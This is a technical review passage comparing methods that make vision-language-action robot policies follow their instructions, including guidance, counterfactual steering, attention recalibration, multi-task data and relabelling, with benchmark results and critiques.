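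Guidance did not help the robot choose between the corn can on the plate and the one in the bowl. The robot had been confusing two unfamiliar targets, and guidance, which amplifies the effect of the words, cannot correct a word that the policy has linked to the wrong place. In the cups scene, the robot still took the middle cup in 12 of 20 trials when told to take a different one.

Fang and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less familiar tasks and ran ten trials of each. Without guidance, π0.5 completed 3 of the 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one per task and 22 with two. With guidance, it completed 8, 20 and 30. One demonstration with guidance worked about as well as two without it. With guidance but no demonstrations, all eight successes came from one task, putting the cup on the plate, which the robot could sometimes do already.

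Planning took 80 milliseconds without guidance, 127 with the training-free version (1.6 times as long) and 133 with a separate network (1.7 times as long). The delay is probably tolerable because each plan covers 15 steps of movement. The separate network also raises memory use from 8.5 to 16.5 GB and takes about three hours to train for LIBERO on eight high-end GPUs.

### Changing the request partway through

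A person may also change the instruction after the robot has started. *DERAIL* (2026) tested this by letting a policy begin one LIBERO-Goal task, replacing the instruction after 10 to 25 steps, and scoring the new task. It covered all 90 ordered pairs of tasks and discarded any movements the policy had already planned for the old task. π0.5 completed 90.0% of the new tasks when the change came at step 10 and 34.4% when it came at step 25.

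Later changes to the instruction are harder for policies to follow because the image soon shows which task is under way, and nearly every demonstration continues with that task. The researchers call the resulting drift towards another task "trajectory hijacking".

Their remedy uses a different comparison from Fang and colleagues'. The formula for counterfactual action guidance can also be written as

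a = a_cond + (ω − 1)(a_cond − a_uncond)

The *DERAIL* method, counterfactual action steering, replaces the text-free plan with the same policy's plans for competing tasks:

a = a_new + λ Σᵢ (1/dᵢ)(a_new − aᵢ)

Here a_new is the plan for the new instruction, aᵢ is the plan for competing task i, λ sets the overall strength, and dᵢ is the average distance from the gripper to the nearest positions recorded in demonstrations of task i. A task counts only if dᵢ is below a threshold, and it counts more as dᵢ gets smaller. The method leaves the gripper's open or close command unchanged, whereas counterfactual action guidance scales the whole plan.

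The researchers also tested Fang and colleagues' training-free guidance. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed, averaged over the four switching times (360 episodes per cell).

| Policy | No guidance | Training-free guidance | Counterfactual action steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 21.9 | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| π0 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 47.5 |
| π0.5 | 62.5 | 67.8 | 72.2 |

This independent test of counterfactual action guidance supports the reported gain for π0.5 but shows none for the other two policies. The group that ran it was promoting a rival method and studying a different problem. Fang and colleagues' own results with the training-free version show the same pattern, as completion of the request hardly changed for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.

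Steering helped more on a second simulated benchmark, built on the CALVIN simulator. When the instruction changed between steps 15 and 21, steering raised completion from 5.8% to 54.6% for π0.5 and from 6.7% to 45.4% for π0. The researchers also told a physical arm running π0 to pick up a red or a blue block, then named the other one. The arm picked up the newly named block in 22 of 80 trials without steering and 52 of 80 with it. The researchers placed the blocks as similarly as possible in both conditions.

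These scores count only completed tasks, so they do not separate choosing the right block from grasping it. Both blocks need the same grasp, which suggests that much of the gain comes from choosing the right block more often. Steering acts only after the instruction changes, so it cannot harm episodes where the instruction stays the same. Planning took 1.54 times as long on average.

The full method needs a list of the scene's tasks and demonstrations of each. A simpler variant uses only the previous instruction as the competitor. On CALVIN, π0 reached 45.4% with the full method and 35.4% with the variant, although the researchers chose the variant's strength by scoring five values on that same test. For a robot that receives a single instruction, an evaluator could use the scene's training task as the competitor instead. The researchers didn't try this on LIBERO-CF, where it would be a natural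 test.

### Moving attention inside the network

Zhang and colleagues, who built the ICBench benchmark of contradictory instructions, change the network's attention instead of its output. Transformers tend to have "attention sinks", tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. The method finds these tokens by their unusually large activations. In some attention heads (parallel attention computations within a layer), it multiplies the attention on sink tokens in the text by 0.6 and redistributes the removed attention among the other text tokens.

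For example, a head might give 60% of its attention to the image, 30% to a sink in the text and 10% to the rest of the instruction. The method would lower the sink's share to 18%, raise the share of the rest of the instruction to 22% and leave the image's at 60%. The formulas only move attention from one part of the text to another, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to stop images from drawing attention away from words.

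The table shows how often the robot still did the original task, before and after recalibration, when the instruction contradicted the scene. These rates are averaged over the four kinds of contradiction. The last column shows success with normal instructions on all three suites.

| Policy | Contradictory, Goal | Contradictory, Spatial and Object | Normal instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 84.8 → 42.3 | 92.8 → 84.5 | 97.1 → 96.7 |
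| π0.5 | 93.0 → 90.4 | 94.9 → 93.1 | 97.8 → 96.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 → 64.8 | 97.0 → 86.8 | 98.0 → 98.5 |

Success with normal instructions hardly changed. The large effects are on Goal, where the policies already depend on their instruction, and π0.5 barely changed anywhere. The result for π0 is also weak evidence about attention, because Zhang and colleagues changed that policy with a different procedure, described only as a "discrete contrastive formulation". OpenVLA-OFT is therefore the only policy for which moving attention clearly had an effect.

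ICBench includes no instructions for a different feasible task, and a policy can lower its score by getting confused, so these scores do not show that a recalibrated policy would do as told. On a physical arm, the recalibrated policy hovered or closed its gripper on nothing, and closing on nothing looks more like confusion than refusal. Zhang and colleagues could check by rewording the instructions without changing their meaning. If the recalibrated policies failed those too, the method would have made them fragile rather than better at following instructions. Apparently no other group has tested the method.

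### Giving a scene more than one task

If a policy ignores its instruction because each training scene had only one task, the direct remedy is to demonstrate several tasks in the same scene. Hou and Zhao did this for 16 of their 59 new LIBERO tasks, using a scripted controller to produce about 150 demonstrations of each. They fine-tuned π0.5 on different mixtures. The table gives the success rate, in percent, on the new tasks included in each mixture.

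| Training data | Demonstrations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new task | 56 | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 5 new tasks and 1 original | 300 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| The same 5 new tasks and all 40 original | about 2,000 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 new tasks | about 2,400 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| The same 16 new tasks and all 40 original | 4,093 | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The 90% score comes from ten attempts at the only task in the training data, so it shows little about whether the policy follows language, and Hou and Zhao attribute it to memorisation. (Their abstract gives the starting score as 0%, not 3.75%.) The 28% score on five tasks is more meaningful, because those tasks conflict with what the policy learned to do in those scenes.

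Hou and Zhao attribute the fall from 28% to 4% to dilution, since the original tasks outnumber the new ones in the larger mixture. But dilution cannot explain the last row, where more than half of the demonstrations come from the new tasks and the score is still close to the starting point. The fourth row is even stranger, because the policy was trained exclusively on 16 tasks and still failed at almost all of them.

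A policy that cannot do its own training tasks has a problem beyond language. All four multi-task runs used 200,000 training steps with eight examples per step and trained only a small set of added parameters, regardless of how much data there was. That may have been too little training for the larger mixtures. Undertraining could therefore explain the failures, although Hou and Zhao conclude that VLA policies have a fundamental difficulty with diverse instructions.

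Retraining also lowered success on the 40 original tasks, from 93.8% to 85.5% with the last mixture in the table and to 89.5% with the one containing five new tasks. Over all 59 new tasks, including 43 that no mixture contained, the two retrained policies succeeded 20.4% and 22.8% of the time, compared with 21.4% before retraining. Hou and Zhao measured only whether the policies completed the requested task, so it isn't clear whether the retrained policies moved toward the right objects more often.

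Fang and colleagues' robot improved much more with much less data, going from 3 to 22 successes in 40 trials with two demonstrations per task. They adjusted all of the network's parameters and started from the version of π0.5 already trained on DROID. They also ran ten trials of each task in a few scenes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that several tasks per scene can work when the policy trains well on them.

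*DERAIL* used steering to produce the extra data, collecting 148 episodes in which a steered π0.5 completed the new task after the instruction changed at step 25. In these episodes, the gripper is near one object and then moves to another, which almost never happens in the original demonstrations. π0.5 was then fine-tuned on these episodes and the 500 original demonstrations. Without steering, the retrained policy completed 52.2% of new tasks after such a change, up from 34.4%. But training on 148 successes from the unsteered policy gave 48.9%, only three fewer episodes out of 90. On CALVIN, steered data had a clear advantage, at 57.1% against 32.5%.

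Other kinds of variety do not have this effect, because changing how a scene looks does not teach a policy that the scene allows more than one task. Fei and colleagues trained a policy called OpenVLA-OFT+ on additional demonstrations with disturbances such as changed viewpoints. It completed 20.6% of the new tasks in the same test, compared with 21.9% for ordinary OpenVLA-OFT.

### Relabelling demonstrations that already exist

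Collecting demonstrations is slow, so some researchers add new labels to existing ones. *CAST* (2025), by Glossop, Chen and colleagues, starts from recordings of robots driving indoors and outdoors. A vision-language model proposes other things the robot could have done at a given moment, and *CAST* adds those instructions to the dataset with matching movements. The same view now appears with several instructions and movements, which raises the entropy H(ℓ | v) without more driving.

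The researchers compared two policies that differed only in whether their training included the added labels. Both navigated well, but the policy trained without the labels mostly ignored language. It could still succeed at "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding collisions leads the robot down the middle anyway, but it struggled when it had to find a particular object.

They also tested the policies on a robot arm with distracting objects on the table. The ordinary policy often wavered between two plausible actions, such as placing an object in a pot or on a cloth, and the relabelled policy succeeded about twice as often. Relabelling therefore seems to help the policy choose between actions. The method depends on the model's judgement of what a robot could do in a scene, but Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) argue in *CounterAlign* that such models are weak at spatial and physical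 reasoning.

Kondoh and colleagues create examples of what not to do by pairing a recorded movement with another instruction from the dataset, so that a reach for the wine bottle is labeled "put the bowl on the stove". A network called a discriminator learns to tell these mismatched pairs from the original ones. The replacement instruction has to be similar enough to the original to make a useful example, but not so similar that the movement would satisfy it too.

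A second discriminator learns to tell the human's movements from the policy's own. The reward for a movement combines the two scores:

r = (1 − w) log D_adv + w log D_rel

D_adv is the estimated probability that the movement came from a human, D_rel is the estimated probability that it fits the instruction, and w sets the balance between them. The policy then trains on the original demonstrations again, but examples with higher expected reward than usual count more. This is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data.

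The table averages their results over the four suites of LIBERO-PRO, in percent. Each suite had 100 trials per condition.

| Training of π0.5 | Different task | Objects moved | Objects look different | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.8 | 26.8 | 86.0 | 94.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without relabelled examples | 31.3 | 37.5 | 82.3 | 96.5 |
| Full method | 41.0 | 40.8 | 81.0 | 96.8 |

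Relabelling accounts for about 10 of the 16 points gained on different tasks, but only about 3 of the 14 gained when objects moved. Weighting the demonstrations by reward accounts for the rest. Success fell by five points on objects with a changed appearance and rose slightly on reworded instructions, which are the closest of these conditions to the ordinary benchmark.

The method is limited, as the entropy argument implies, because the mismatched pairs train only the reward, and the policy still learns only from correct pairs. In a LIBERO-Object scene, every correct pair shows the same task, whatever its weight. Success on different tasks in that suite reached 26%, compared with 22% without relabelled examples. Relabelling helped more on LIBERO-Goal, where several instructions share a scene, raising success from 29% to 46%.

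Kondoh and colleagues report success at the changed task but not which object the robot reached for. In their trials on a physical robot, they moved the objects but kept the instructions the same. The gains in those trials, such as the rise from 60% to 85% on putting dishes in a rack, are therefore evidence about finding and handling objects, not about following a changed instruction.

### Changing the training objective

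Lian and colleagues build the comparison with a text-free policy into training. They add 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, to the vision-language model. These tokens gather information from the image and the text, and only their activations reach the component that produces movement. In π0 and GR00T, that component typically receives the activations of every input token. The bottleneck lets one network run with or without the text, and ensures that in the text-free run the text cannot affect the movement by another path.

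Training then favours movements that are more probable with the instruction than without it, as measured by

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v)

This penalises a movement that the image alone already makes likely. If both estimates are accurate, this quantity averages to the mutual information I(ℓ; a | v). That is zero in a scene that always comes with the same instruction, so there is no real gain to reward there. The objective should help most on data in which similar scenes come with different instructions, such as the large real-robot collections where Lian and colleagues found that text lowered the loss.

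In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Zhan, Chen and colleagues combine new training text with a correction at run time. A language model writes many rewordings of each instruction, and training minimises the policy's average loss over all of them. This should make the policy respond in the same way to "put the bowl on the stove" and "set the bowl on the hob". The rewordings don't add any tasks, so in a scene with only one task the words change while the movement stays the same, which could teach the policy to ignore the words.

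The run-time correction therefore has to make the policy switch tasks. Like counterfactual action guidance, it penalises movements the policy would make from the image alone, so it should face the same limit when the instruction barely changes the plan.

LIBERO-CF and Hou and Zhao's benchmark, the swap tests that show how much guidance helps π0.5, do not include policies trained with Lian and colleagues' or Zhan and colleagues' method, so they give no figures for comparing either method with guidance. A fair comparison would also have to report how often the robot did the training task, because guidance lowered that rate much more than it raised the rate of following the changed instruction.
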